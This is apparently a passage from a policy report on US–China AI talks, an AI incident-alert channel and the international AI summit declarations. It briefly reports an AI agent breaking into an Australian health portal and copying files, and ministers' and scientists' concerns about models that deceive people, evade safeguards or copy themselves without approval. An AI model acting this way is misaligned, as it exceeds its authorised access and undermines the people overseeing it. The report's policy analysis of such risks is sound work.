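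The two institutes also belonged to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which began work in November 2024. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name describes work that any government can support, and it probably made it easier for the American centre to remain a member. However, it no longer mentions safety, which is the purpose of the measurement.

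The institutes' names changed more than their work. Both still test advanced models for dangerous abilities, and Britain's AI Security Institute still provides the secretariat for the International AI Safety Report. But Britain's institute also narrowed its remit when it changed its name. Someone comparing "AI safety" budgets before and after 2025 could easily mistake the renaming for a cut, or overlook a real cut because of it.

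Much of this distinction disappears in Chinese, where the most natural translation of Britain's old and new names is the same, because *anquan* is used for both "safety" and "security". China's counterpart, which began work in 2025, is called the China AI Safety and Development Association in English, but its Chinese name has "research network" instead of "association" and puts development before *anquan*.

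### Whether definitions have to come first

The case for settling terms before anything else has three premises:

1. An agreement is worth little unless the parties can tell whether each of them is keeping it.
2. They can tell only if they agree on which cases its words cover.
3. They will agree on that only if they define the words before they sign.

Kimmel relies on something like the first two premises when he writes that an agreement on terms the countries define differently "carries little weight". But diplomats often leave a term vague on purpose, so that each side can sign now and argue about its meaning later. If such agreements work, at least one of the two premises is wrong.

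The first premise is true of promises to do something specific, but some agreements have other uses. At their Beijing summit in May 2026, Trump and Xi both endorsed "a constructive relationship of strategic stability". *China and the U.S. Agreed to 'Strategic Stability' in Beijing* (Liu, 2026) compares the two governments' accounts. In Washington the phrase usually suggests reducing risks between rivals, while in Beijing it also means respecting China's "core interests", including Taiwan, which the White House fact sheet did not mention. Liu calls the result "a mutually useful ambiguity". Nobody could test whether either country was keeping such a promise, but it let both leaders claim success and keep meeting.

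But vague phrases can shift toward one side's interpretation. In May the White House based the relationship on "fairness and reciprocity". By September, Xinhua's list read "respect, fairness and reciprocity", which restored the part of Beijing's reading that Washington had left out.

An older example shows how long ambiguity can last. When the United States and China established diplomatic relations in 1979, the English text of their communiqué said that Washington "acknowledges" the Chinese position that Taiwan is part of China. The Chinese text used *chengren*, which usually means "recognises" and sounds more like agreement. American officials told the Senate that the English version was the one that bound them. The two governments have argued about the meaning ever since, but they have also kept embassies in each other's capitals, which they might not have opened if they had insisted on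 settling the word first.

The second premise holds up better, but agreeing on a definition isn't enough to satisfy it. In 2015 Xi and President Barack Obama agreed that neither government would steal trade secrets through hacking "with the intent of providing competitive advantages" to companies. Both sides knew what "intent" meant, but as Kimmel points out, neither trusted the other to judge it. Parties can also agree on cases without a general definition. For example, they could list ten past AI incidents and mark which ones they would have reported.

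The third premise is the weakest, because parties can sign first and settle the details later if they create a body to do so. The EU published its guidelines on what counts as an AI system six months after the AI Act entered into force. The ABM Treaty of 1972 set up a commission where American and Soviet officials could discuss ambiguous situations.

That treaty also shows how waiting can cause problems. It defined an anti-ballistic missile system as one "currently consisting of" interceptor missiles, launchers and radars. In 1985 the Reagan administration, which wanted to develop lasers and other new defences in space, announced that the treaty allowed more testing of such technology than earlier administrations had thought. Many senators and former negotiators disagreed, and the dispute went on for years. Technology took thirteen years to expose the gap in that definition. This can happen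 faster with AI, and the OECD had to revise its first definition of an AI system after about four years.

Some agreements need more precise shared terms than others. Leaders can declare that humans should stay in control of AI without defining "control", and the declaration may help to start talks. An incident channel needs more precision, because an official might have only a few hours to decide whether an event is serious enough to call the other side. The United States and China don't need to agree on whether the technology is artificial intelligence or superintelligence, but they do need a list of the events that require a call.

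## From unofficial to official talks between the United States and China

When the United States and China agreed on an incident channel in September 2026, experts from the two countries had spent seven years discussing AI and national security in private. Some of their conclusions later appeared in official statements. These talks are therefore a good test of whether track two work reaches governments, although officials can also come to the same conclusions on their own.

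### The Tsinghua–Brookings dialogue

The Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, and Tsinghua University's security studies centre (CISS) began their dialogue in 2019. According to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, two philanthropies, the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation, fund the dialogue, and the teams meet in neutral countries. They held their ninth round in Munich in February 2024 and their thirteenth in Dubai in November 2025. They have averaged about two rounds a year and continued meeting through a pandemic and two changes of American president.

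Many participants have worked in government. Ryan Hass of Brookings helped run Xi's previous state visit to Washington when he was an official, and his colleague David Edelman also served in government. Colin Kahl, a former senior Pentagon official, spoke at the Dubai round alongside Da Wei, the director of the Tsinghua centre.

By the spring of 2024 the two teams had agreed that weapons using AI should comply with the laws of war, including the rules that attackers must distinguish soldiers from civilians and avoid disproportionate harm. They had also agreed that such weapons should operate under appropriate human oversight, and that humans, not AI systems, must control the final decision to use nuclear weapons. By then they had started work on their glossary.

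They test such ideas in scenario exercises. In Dubai, one dealt with non-state actors, such as terrorists, who threaten national security, and another with AI systems that behave inconsistently. Tsinghua CISS published the topics but not what the participants decided, so outsiders cannot tell whether the two teams would have handled an emergency in compatible ways.

In a Brookings podcast from July 2026, Hass asked Edelman how he answers people who are cynical about track two. Edelman replied that officials have no time for 100-hour dialogues or 50-page studies, so they rely on outsiders to explore options. He said governments can then adopt some of the ideas or walk away, with "total deniability". Such deniability would also make it hard for researchers to prove that an idea came from a private meeting.

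Tracing an idea to one meeting is even harder because American and Chinese experts also met through the Thailand series on testing military AI, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, the National Committee's group on the digital economy and the track 1.5 dialogue in Beijing.

### The Geneva meeting, May 2024

Biden and Xi agreed to official talks on AI when they met near San Francisco on 15 November 2023. Their officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024, but the two sides wanted to discuss different things.

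The choice of delegates suggests that the two governments had different aims. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* explains that the White House's National Security Council and the State Department led the American team, which included senior officials who worked on AI safety and critical technologies. The Americans wanted a specialised channel for managing risks. China's team came mainly from the foreign ministry department that handles North America, with support from technology agencies. Beijing seems to have treated AI as one part of a wider effort to stabilise the relationship, as it had with climate change.

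The Americans complained about the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese about American restrictions on their AI industry, including export controls on chips. The meeting produced no joint statement or project, although both governments called the discussion constructive.

Hass later described the meeting as "shambolic" and blamed poor diplomatic preparation, while Geopolitechs considers a calm conversation between two governments so suspicious of each other a meaningful step. Hass may be inclined to judge the officials harshly because he helps run an unofficial alternative, but the two governments' accounts support his point about mismatched agendas.

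Track two talks did not prevent this failure. Weeks before the Geneva meeting, Brookings published a list of subjects that the officials could usefully discuss. It included accidental military escalation, cyberattacks on hospitals and power grids, the release of dangerous pathogens, and faked videos of political leaders, but not chip controls. Unofficial talks can prepare topics that experts on both sides find useful, but they cannot stop a government from using the official meeting to raise its main grievance.

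### Did experts shape the nuclear statement?

Six months after the Geneva talks, Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, written in mid-2026, called this the only concrete understanding on AI the two countries had reached.

The timing is one piece of evidence for track two's influence. The Tsinghua and Brookings teams had agreed on almost the same sentence at least six months earlier, and Brookings had published it. Shanahan, who took part in track two talks, credits them with the result. The organisers also worked discreetly, partly to help the two governments gain the confidence to discuss such sensitive questions directly.

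In its 2022 review of nuclear policy, the Pentagon had already promised to keep a human "in the loop" for decisions on nuclear use, so the American government did not need experts to give it the idea. In May 2024 a State Department official publicly invited China and Russia to make the same commitment. If the unofficial talks changed any government's position, it was probably China's. The Pugwash conferences may have worked in the same way before the ABM Treaty.

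China's agreement also has rival explanations. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, a newsletter article from May 2026, credits the official meeting in Geneva with producing the statement. Both leaders also gave up little by making the promise, since neither is likely to have wanted a machine to start a nuclear war.

There is good public evidence that experts from both countries agreed on the principle before their presidents did. The evidence that the experts made the presidents' agreement easier is only suggestive, because it rests on timing and the word of a participant. No public evidence indicates that the statement would have failed without them. For the test ban, historians have an exchange of letters in which Khrushchev raised the Pugwash scientists' black boxes and Kennedy replied. No comparable document has appeared for the Lima statement. Testimony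 from a Chinese official who worked on it would do most to settle whether the experts helped.

Official talks have also influenced unofficial ones. In Dubai, the experts started their discussion of AI and nuclear weapons from the Lima statement. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at the Tsinghua centre, has proposed extending the statement to Britain, France and Russia. He also wants more detailed rules for assessing risk, because he considers a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic. The Lima statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. It does not address, for example, whether AI may help to detect an incoming missile, and a false alarm from such a system could mislead the person making that decision.

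### From a two-year gap to an agreement

The Geneva talks had no second round. The channel lapsed when Trump replaced Biden in January 2025, as did the State Department post held by one of the American team's leaders. Export controls on chips then dominated the two governments' dealings over AI. The experts kept meeting, but officials did not hold formal talks on AI again until September 2026, 28 months after Geneva.

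Trump and Xi restarted the process in Beijing in May 2026. According to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), a foreign ministry spokesperson announced on 19 May that the two countries had agreed to hold government talks. The White House made no matching announcement at the time. Trump told Fox News that he and Xi had discussed guardrails, but that it was "a little hard" to adopt them while competing. Bessent was more definite, promising a protocol to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. He expected talks within four to eight weeks, but they took about eighteen weeks to begin.

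Relations over AI got worse in the meantime, as Xiao Qian, the Tsinghua centre's deputy director, describes in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026). Over the summer, Bessent floated sanctions against Chinese AI companies after American accusations that they had copied abilities from American models. A Chinese vulnerability database reported what it called a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and the technology company Alibaba banned its staff from using Claude. Xiao also criticises Beijing for not publishing an agenda for the talks, which left Washington to propose most of the topics.

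Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, finally met Vice Premier He Lifeng and the trade negotiator Li Chenggang at JPMorgan's headquarters in New York on 20 September, four days before Xi was due at the White House. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the Americans suggested that each country notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. Greer kept chip controls off the agenda, which avoided the dispute that had divided the Geneva meeting but also excluded the subject Beijing most wanted to reopen.

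Bessent told reporters that he wanted "a shared vision of common goals and common threats" (Sedensky, *Bessent*, 2026). China's commerce ministry was more reserved, calling the session the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism, without describing the American proposal (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

By the end of Xi's visit on 26 September, both governments had announced a regular dialogue and a channel for AI incidents, though they disagreed over what to call the technology. China also announced that the two countries would sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, according to AP's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

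A week later, however, Bessent still described the channel as a future plan. He told Axios that he planned to propose a notification process and thought Beijing would agree (Brown, 2026, *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China*). Most likely, the leaders had agreed to have a channel and left their officials to work out how to use it.

Experts had suggested something similar beforehand. In May, Xiao called for a way to communicate about AI incidents, and on 3 September, less than three weeks before the New York talks, Xiao proposed emergency contact points between agencies. This is weaker evidence of the experts' influence than the nuclear case, because hotlines are a familiar idea and the attack on Hugging Face that summer gave officials a new reason to want one. Even if the idea came from the experts, the governments did not announce the details the experts had worked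 out.

### What each government wants

Bessent set out American aims in a speech on 10 November, covered in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He wanted the dialogue to guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings. He also expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on "keeping human judgment firmly in command". He had earlier focused particularly on criminals and terrorists, who can download powerful Chinese models with few safeguards.

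Others in the administration want to limit what the talks can become. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

China's stated aims are broader and less specific. In May its foreign ministry spoke of promoting the development of AI, improving its governance and serving "the common welfare of the international community". In Geneva, China had argued that the UN should play a central role, a position Washington did not endorse. Xie Feng, the Chinese ambassador to the United States, compared safety work to checking the brakes before setting off.

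The two countries' aims overlap most on non-state actors and on keeping people in control, but conflict over chips and who should write global rules. Bessent's plan to compare tests of unreleased models might also be difficult to carry out. Cai Cuihong, of Fudan University in Shanghai, supports exchanges on how to evaluate models, but warns that China would not accept being "folded passively" into reviews that the United States designed alone.

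### Shenzhen and the November session

Three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. Xiao had advised both governments to avoid new restrictions just before a dialogue. The meeting went ahead anyway, and Bessent then announced the understanding on human involvement in military decisions.

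The Tsinghua and Brookings teams had agreed years earlier that weapons using AI need human oversight, so here too experts reached a related idea first. But Bessent's version also covers military decisions. He said that competition over AI would not affect the understanding.

China has not confirmed the military understanding, and Xinhua's account of the meeting does not mention it, the incident channel or the new dialogue. Chinese experts, by contrast, openly describe the Lima statement as a consensus between the two presidents. If the Tsinghua centre began to describe the Shenzhen understanding the same way, that would be an early sign that Beijing accepts it.

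The new dialogue was also due to hold a session in November, which Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) had announced as "the next round". As of 17 November, the governments had still not given a date, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). By 5 December, neither government had publicly reported that the session took place.

The two sides may have met quietly, or they may count the leaders' conversation in Shenzhen as a meeting, since Bessent had predicted that it would "advance" the dialogue. Otherwise they missed the only deadline in the September agreement on AI. A delay of a few weeks would matter little in itself, but without an explanation, outsiders can't tell whether the dialogue has gone beyond an announcement.

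### What an incident channel needs

The OpenAI agent that broke into an Australian health portal in June 2026 went unnoticed until August. If the portal had belonged to a Chinese ministry and Chinese engineers had found the agent first, they would have seen an American system copying government files. They might reasonably have concluded that the United States was spying on them.

For the channel to help, OpenAI would have to discover the intrusion and tell the US government. An American official would have to decide it was serious enough to report, and know whom to call. Someone in Beijing would have to answer, understand the explanation and pass it to the people considering a response. If any of these steps failed, the Chinese government would have to guess what had happened.

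| What the channel needs | A possible version | Public by early December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| A definition of an incident | An AI malfunction, misuse or break-in that endangers life or property and needs an urgent, large-scale response | No |
| An alert threshold | Levels of severity, each with a time limit for calling | No; Bessent has spoken only of "serious" incidents |
| Staffed contacts | A named office in each country, with technical experts on call | No |
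| A duty to answer | An acknowledgement within a fixed number of hours | No |

The definition in the table comes from *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, a provisional design that the IAPS researchers Karson and Koh published after the Beijing summit. The definition is sensible for emergencies, and it deliberately leaves out gradual problems such as a model that slowly becomes less accurate. The Australian break-in would probably not meet it, because the intrusion endangered nobody and needed no large-scale response. The American proposal in New York, which was limited to national security events, might also have excluded the break-in. But another country could mistake an event like this for an attack.

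A threshold based on what the other side might see would work better here. Each government could promise to call whenever it learned that an AI system from its country had entered one of the other's government networks, even if the damage was small. But this rule would produce more calls, some about trivial events, and officials might stop taking them seriously.

Karson and Koh suggest drawing staff from the State Department and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) on the American side, and from the foreign ministry and the internet regulator on the Chinese side. Each side would then have diplomats who know how to deliver the message and technical staff who understand it. Karson and Koh prefer civilian agencies because military channels tend to close when relations sour.

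Governments may have good reasons to keep some of these details secret. A published threshold could reveal what a country can detect. But governments could name the responsible offices and announce that a test call took place without revealing anything sensitive.

### The call China did not take

In early February 2023 a Chinese balloon drifted across the United States. The US government called it a spy balloon, while the Chinese government said it was a civilian airship blown off course. After an American fighter shot it down on 4 February, the US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, asked for a secure call with his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe. China declined, and its defence ministry later said that the United States had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation.

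The two militaries already had a Defense Telephone Link for such occasions. The equipment worked, and China had not formally suspended the line. Beijing had also left it unused in 2022, when Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. Karson and Koh add that calls on a separate hotline between Beijing and Washington went unanswered in 1999, after American bombs hit China's embassy in Belgrade, and in 2001, after an American spy plane and a Chinese fighter collided. Even in calmer times, the defence link requires 48 hours' notice for a call.

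These cases suggest that China may use silence to show displeasure. An AI channel could also go unanswered, especially if an incident happened during a dispute over Taiwan. Karson and Koh's design would not rule this out, because they propose a voluntary channel without enforceable commitments. They hope that frequent, routine exchanges would keep the channel in use.

But an AI alert differs from the call about the balloon, which Austin made to discuss an event both governments already knew about. An alert would give the other government information it lacked, and therefore a selfish reason to answer. The greater danger may be that nobody calls, because a government would have to admit that one of its companies had lost track of an AI system, and perhaps reveal a weakness the other could exploit. A duty to notify therefore matters at least as much as a duty to answer.

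### Whether bureaucracy is the obstacle

Asia Society argues that even willing leaders would struggle to make such arrangements work, because neither government has an institution that can both understand frontier AI and act on what it learns. It calls this the "expertise-authority gap".

In the United States, CAISI has the most experience testing frontier models, but it cannot stop a company from releasing one. It also has little political protection. In April 2026 the White House forced out its new head, Collin Burns, after four days because he had previously worked at Anthropic. The National Security Agency has much more power, but as an intelligence agency it would be an awkward partner for talks with China. Bessent leads the talks because they grew out of trade negotiations, although the Treasury has few staff for the task and little experience with AI.

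China divides responsibility for AI among its internet regulator, several ministries, the security services and the army. None of them has clear authority to evaluate the risks of the most advanced models. But China's 2025 national emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics, so the government at least expects to have to respond to AI incidents.

According to Asia Society, the Geneva talks lapsed mainly because they were run by generalists who lacked the technical knowledge or authority that frontier AI requires. It says that when leaders endorse talks without building institutions to continue them, they create a channel for communication but no lasting process.

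This explains the September agreement well. Trade officials could agree that a channel should exist, but they were not the right people to decide which failures of an AI agent warrant a call. It explains the end of the Geneva talks less well, because a new president with little interest in his predecessor's dialogue could have dropped it no matter how expert its staff were. It does not explain the balloon episode, because both militaries had the expertise needed to talk by phone.

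Xiao uses the same phrase about expertise and authority and agrees that both governments need more capacity. But she thinks the main obstacles to preventing misuse by non-state actors are "less technical than political", since experts already discuss many of the issues in unofficial meetings. Asia Society also accepts that mistrust remains fundamental.

If capacity is the main obstacle, the channel should become useful once each country names an office and staffs it with people who understand the technology, even if relations are poor. If politics is the main obstacle, even a well-staffed channel would go unused during the next serious dispute. Routine test calls would help show which obstacle is the main one, if the governments disclosed whether the calls continued after new chip controls or a crisis over Taiwan.

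## Summit declarations

The United States and China also discuss AI at a larger forum, the series of international summits that Britain started at Bletchley Park in November 2023. South Korea hosted the second in May 2024, France the third in February 2025 and India the fourth in February 2026. Each summit ended with a declaration, a non-binding text in which states set out shared views or aims. Only the first and fourth declarations have both American and Chinese support.

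### How governments write a declaration

The host country writes the first draft and sends it to the governments it has invited. The leaders' deputies, often called sherpas, then negotiate the wording. They put square brackets around words that a government has not accepted. For example, a draft might read "[safe and] trustworthy AI" if one country wanted "safe" and another did not. The deputies try to remove every bracket before the summit by choosing one version, finding a vaguer word or deleting the passage.

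Some hosts consult more widely before a summit. Singh and Verdier's *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance* describes a working group that met for seven months before the Paris summit. It brought together 29 states, six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil society groups to look for points of consensus. The companies and civil society groups could help survey the subject, but only governments and international organisations could sign the result.

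The text of a summit declaration is usually settled before the leaders arrive. The Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration (New Delhi, 18-19 February 2026)* (2026) contains India's revised draft, which reached EU member states nine days before the summit adopted the declaration. The draft listed the endorsing countries as "A", "B" and "C", but otherwise differs from the final version, in the Embassy of India in Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), only by a few small corrections. The word "safety" was already missing from the draft, so it was not dropped as a last-minute concession at the summit.

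Before the Paris summit, EU member states voted in writing on whether the European Commission should endorse the statement on the Union's behalf. According to the Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025), voting ended on 6 February, four days before the summit opened, and all member states voted in favour. Italy added that it would decide later whether to join a planned platform for public-interest AI, because it did not yet have enough details.

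A leader who dislikes the finished text of a summit declaration can sign it anyway or decline to sign. No single country can veto the declaration, as it could under the consensus rule, so the host can still issue it if a country refuses.

Hosts also shape the outcome by choosing whom to invite. Britain invited China to Bletchley Park, and China joined the declaration published on the first day. On the second day, ten countries and the EU met companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to discuss testing new models. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) does not list China among the participants. The same ten countries and the EU later signed the leaders' declaration in Seoul. Britain could therefore include China in a general declaration and leave the more specific work to a smaller group of friendly governments.

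### What a signature obliges a state to do

Signing a summit declaration creates no legal obligation. A government could have endorsed the Bletchley Declaration and closed its AI testing programme a week later without breaking any rule. The EU handles these declarations under its procedure for non-binding instruments. No parliament has to ratify them, and no court or committee hears complaints about them.

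Countries can also easily join a declaration after its summit. New Zealand joined the Bletchley Declaration almost a year later. Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined the New Delhi Declaration within days, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026).

Diplomats pay close attention to the verbs in summit declarations. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023), governments "resolve" to work together to "identify, understand and as appropriate act" on the risks of frontier AI. "Resolve" is fairly strong, but each government decides for itself what is appropriate. In New Delhi, governments mostly "take note of" schemes, which in diplomatic usage means acknowledging that they exist without necessarily approving of them.

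A signature can still have political effects. Other governments can quote the text back at a signatory, and officials can cite it when they ask for a budget. Promises to meet again are also easy to check. The governments at Bletchley Park said they looked forward to meeting again in 2024, and they met in Seoul that May. They also started the International AI Safety Report. But a new government may care little about what its predecessor signed. The United States signed the Seoul Declaration under Biden and refused to sign the Paris statement nine months later under Trump.

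### The four summits compared

Governments produced two main texts in Seoul, a short declaration by leaders and a longer statement by ministers. The table covers both.

| Summit | Who signed | Severe risk | Reliability | Task | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU; New Zealand later | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm" from frontier AI | No direct mention; calls for safety testing | Build a shared understanding of the risks, and national policies to match | A meeting in 2024 |
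| Seoul, May 2024 | Leaders: 10 countries and the EU. Ministers: 27 countries and the EU | Ministers name help with chemical or biological weapons, and systems that evade human oversight | Ministers aim for "safe, secure and trustworthy AI" | Ministers aim to propose thresholds for severe risk | Before the Paris summit |
| Paris, February 2025 | 61 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | No mention of catastrophe or loss of control | Aims for "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI | None on severe risk | Other conferences due in 2025 |
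| New Delhi, February 2026 | 89 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund | None | Calls for "secure, trustworthy and robust AI" | None; lists voluntary schemes | None |

The Seoul ministers gave the most specific account of severe risk. They were concerned about models that might deceive people, get around safeguards or copy themselves without human approval. Two months earlier, scientists at the IDAIS meeting in Beijing had listed deception and unapproved replication as red lines. The ministers may have taken these ideas from the scientists, or both groups may have drawn on the same research.

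China had joined the Bletchley Declaration but did not sign the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). The list of signatories in the version from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications also omits Brazil and Ireland, which had been at Bletchley Park, but includes Mexico and New Zealand.

Reliability gets much less attention than safety. Apart from "trustworthy", the closest term is "robust", which appears in the New Delhi text and usually means that a system keeps working under unusual conditions. Governments did not agree at any of the four summits on what level of performance a system should reach or who should measure it, so a hospital that bought a faulty diagnostic tool could not use these texts to hold the supplier to a standard.

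### Why the United States and Britain did not sign in Paris

The Paris statement was mainly about access to AI, sustainability, jobs and the public interest. Business Standard counted 58 signatory countries, plus the EU and the African Union, and Climate Action later counted 61. China, India, France and Germany signed, but the United States and Britain did not.

A British government spokesperson said that Britain agreed with much of the statement, but that it did not "provide enough practical clarity on global governance" or sufficiently address "harder questions around national security".

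The closest thing to an American explanation is Vice President JD Vance's speech at the summit. "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety," he told the other leaders, before turning to AI's opportunities. He warned that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry".

Britain wanted more detail on governance, while Vance worried about too much governance, so a compromise that satisfied one government might have put off the other.

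Britain's complaint about national security was partly about the whole series of summits. According to a note at the top of Digital Watch's text of the *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), the statement covers only civil uses of AI, "in line with the approach of previous Summits". Britain had designed the first of these. But national security includes more than military uses. Governments can discuss terrorists using a commercial chatbot to plan an attack without discussing their own weapons, as the Seoul ministers had done.

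### Who signed in New Delhi

A year later, both governments endorsed the New Delhi declaration, as did China, Russia and all 27 EU member states. The last three countries to join brought the number of endorsers to 91, including two organisations, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development.

The New Delhi declaration's wording may explain why the Trump administration found it easier to accept. It uses the word "voluntary" ten times and mentions "respecting national sovereignty" and "industry-led voluntary measures". Its schemes include a charter on wider access to AI, a collection of successful uses that other countries can copy, and a "Trusted AI Commons" of tools and benchmarks. TRT World's *Nations call for trustworthy, secure AI in New Delhi declaration* (2026) noted that the declaration contains no concrete commitments.

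Britain's signature is harder to explain, because its stated objections to the Paris statement would apply at least as well to the New Delhi text. That text is no clearer about global governance, and it mentions the security of AI systems but not national security. Britain may have changed its mind about what such declarations are for, or it may not have wanted to stay out of a text that almost everyone else had accepted.

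### Whether the series lost its purpose

Britain hosted a "Safety Summit", France an "Action Summit" and India an "Impact Summit". Critics think the series lost its purpose as its subject changed. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the Paris summit a "missed opportunity" and wanted the next one to pay more attention to the risks of fast progress.

The texts support much of this criticism. At Bletchley Park, governments affirmed that deepening their understanding of "these potential risks" was "especially urgent". In New Delhi, governments noted that deepening their understanding of "the potential security aspects" remained "important". The New Delhi declaration does not contain the words "safety" or "risk".

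The ministers at Seoul wanted proposals for risk thresholds in time for the Paris summit, but the Paris statement contains no thresholds and does not explain what happened to the work. This omission is better evidence of how the summits changed than their wording, which can be misleading, as the renamed safety institutes show. Governments had begun to turn a shared worry into limits that outsiders could check, but they stopped doing so through the summits.

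The Bletchley Park declaration was less focused than critics can make it sound. It also covers food security, biodiversity and help for developing countries. On frontier AI, governments mostly agreed to study the risks and to make their own policies. The summits have since moved away from severe risk, but they never produced strong commitments on it.

Some governments have since written stronger texts about severe risk outside the summit series. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, September 2026), backed by 21 countries and the European Commission, calls for mandatory testing and for governments to share reports of serious incidents. Its signatories also asked UN members to consider an oversight body that would set standards, verify compliance and convene states when AI crossed agreed thresholds. Stanciuc pointed out that the United States and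 China did not sign, nor did Britain, France or India, which had hosted three of the four summits.

France then hosted a separate meeting on 9 November 2026, which produced a milder text. *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026) lists nine signatory countries: Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone. Nine companies also signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) names only six of the countries, probably because the list was still growing.

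This declaration deals directly with loss of control. The signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format and to build a shared public repository. They were more cautious about incidents, recognising the value of sharing timely information and of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". The declaration sets no deadlines. The French Center for AI Safety, which helps run the campaign for red lines, complained that it was too weak.

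Bessent took part in the discussions, but the United States did not sign. Neither did China, Google or Meta.

The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) credits earlier efforts, including the companies' commitments in Seoul and the September call, but does not mention the declarations from Bletchley Park, Paris or New Delhi. Even France, a former host, seems to have found little in the last two declarations to build on for a text about safety.

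### Whether it gained the countries an agreement needs

Others think the summit series improved by reaching more of the world. Nolan (2026), in *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, notes that India's was the first summit in the global South. The Week's *88 countries, organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026) argues that India "widened the lens" from frontier risks to growth and social inclusion. On this view, poorer countries will not help enforce rules they had no part in writing, so a lasting agreement has to include them and address what they want.

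The endorsements support part of this argument. Of the 28 countries that endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, all but Nigeria and Türkiye also endorsed the New Delhi declaration. So did more than 60 others, including Bangladesh, Bolivia, Ethiopia, Fiji and Senegal. This was a real gain, given how many countries the UN panel found missing from the main discussions of AI governance.

These countries also matter for safety because criminals can run a freely downloadable model almost anywhere, and an incident reporting system that covered only rich countries would miss attacks on people elsewhere.

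But endorsing the New Delhi declaration reveals little about whether a country would accept limits on AI. Russia and Ukraine both endorsed it, as did Israel and Iran, which suggests that it requires very little of them. A government can support cheaper access to computing power without agreeing to independent tests of its companies' models.

The United States and China, the two countries that matter most for rules on frontier AI, took part in the summits from the start. China did not sign in Seoul, and the United States did not sign in Paris. Both returned to sign a later text, which set no task on severe risk.

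After the Bletchley Declaration, stronger texts had fewer signatories. Twenty-seven countries signed the ministers' statement in Seoul, 21 joined the September call and nine signed the November declaration, while far more signed the weaker texts in Paris and New Delhi. But the Bletchley Declaration mentions "catastrophic" harm and had the support of 28 countries, including the United States and China, so governments may not have to choose between a broad group and a strong text. American policy also changed between the second and third summits, just as the number of signatories grew. Four summits are too few to separate the effect of weaker wording from that of the change in American policy.

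The first reading fits the texts better. The second is right about attendance, but no one can say the summits have brought an agreement on safety closer until the new members accept a specific task.

### Geneva, June 2027

Switzerland will host the fifth summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, under the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust", according to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). A series of preparatory events, called Road to Geneva, will be open to governments, companies, researchers and civil society. Swiss president Guy Parmelin announced in New Delhi that his country would host the summit and said the United Arab Emirates would host the following one in 2028, Swissinfo (2026) reported.

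The Swiss government has two priorities, prosperity for all and the "trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI". The second restores the word "safe", which was missing in New Delhi, but applies it only to use. At Bletchley Park, governments had wanted AI to be safe in its design, development and deployment as well. An organiser who took the Swiss wording literally could invite hospitals and banks to discuss how they use AI and leave out what laboratories should build.

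The Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) names Fabiola Gianotti, a former head of the physics laboratory CERN, as the government's delegate for the summit. It estimates that the main event will cost about 6 million Swiss francs and rules out sponsor influence on the agenda or the political results. The Swiss aim to develop "partnerships, initiatives and joint approaches" that outlast the meeting. The announcement does not mention a declaration. In *From New Delhi to Geneva*, Thomas Schneider, a Swiss ambassador, promises to build on the outcomes of all four earlier summits, which could include the Seoul ministers' unfinished work on thresholds.

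Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, said in September 2026 that he wanted to broker a global agreement on AI during Britain's coming presidency of the G20. The G20 includes the United States, China and India, none of which signed the September call or the November declaration, and it is much smaller than the gathering in New Delhi.

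## Commitments that can be checked: company frameworks, reporting and joint testing

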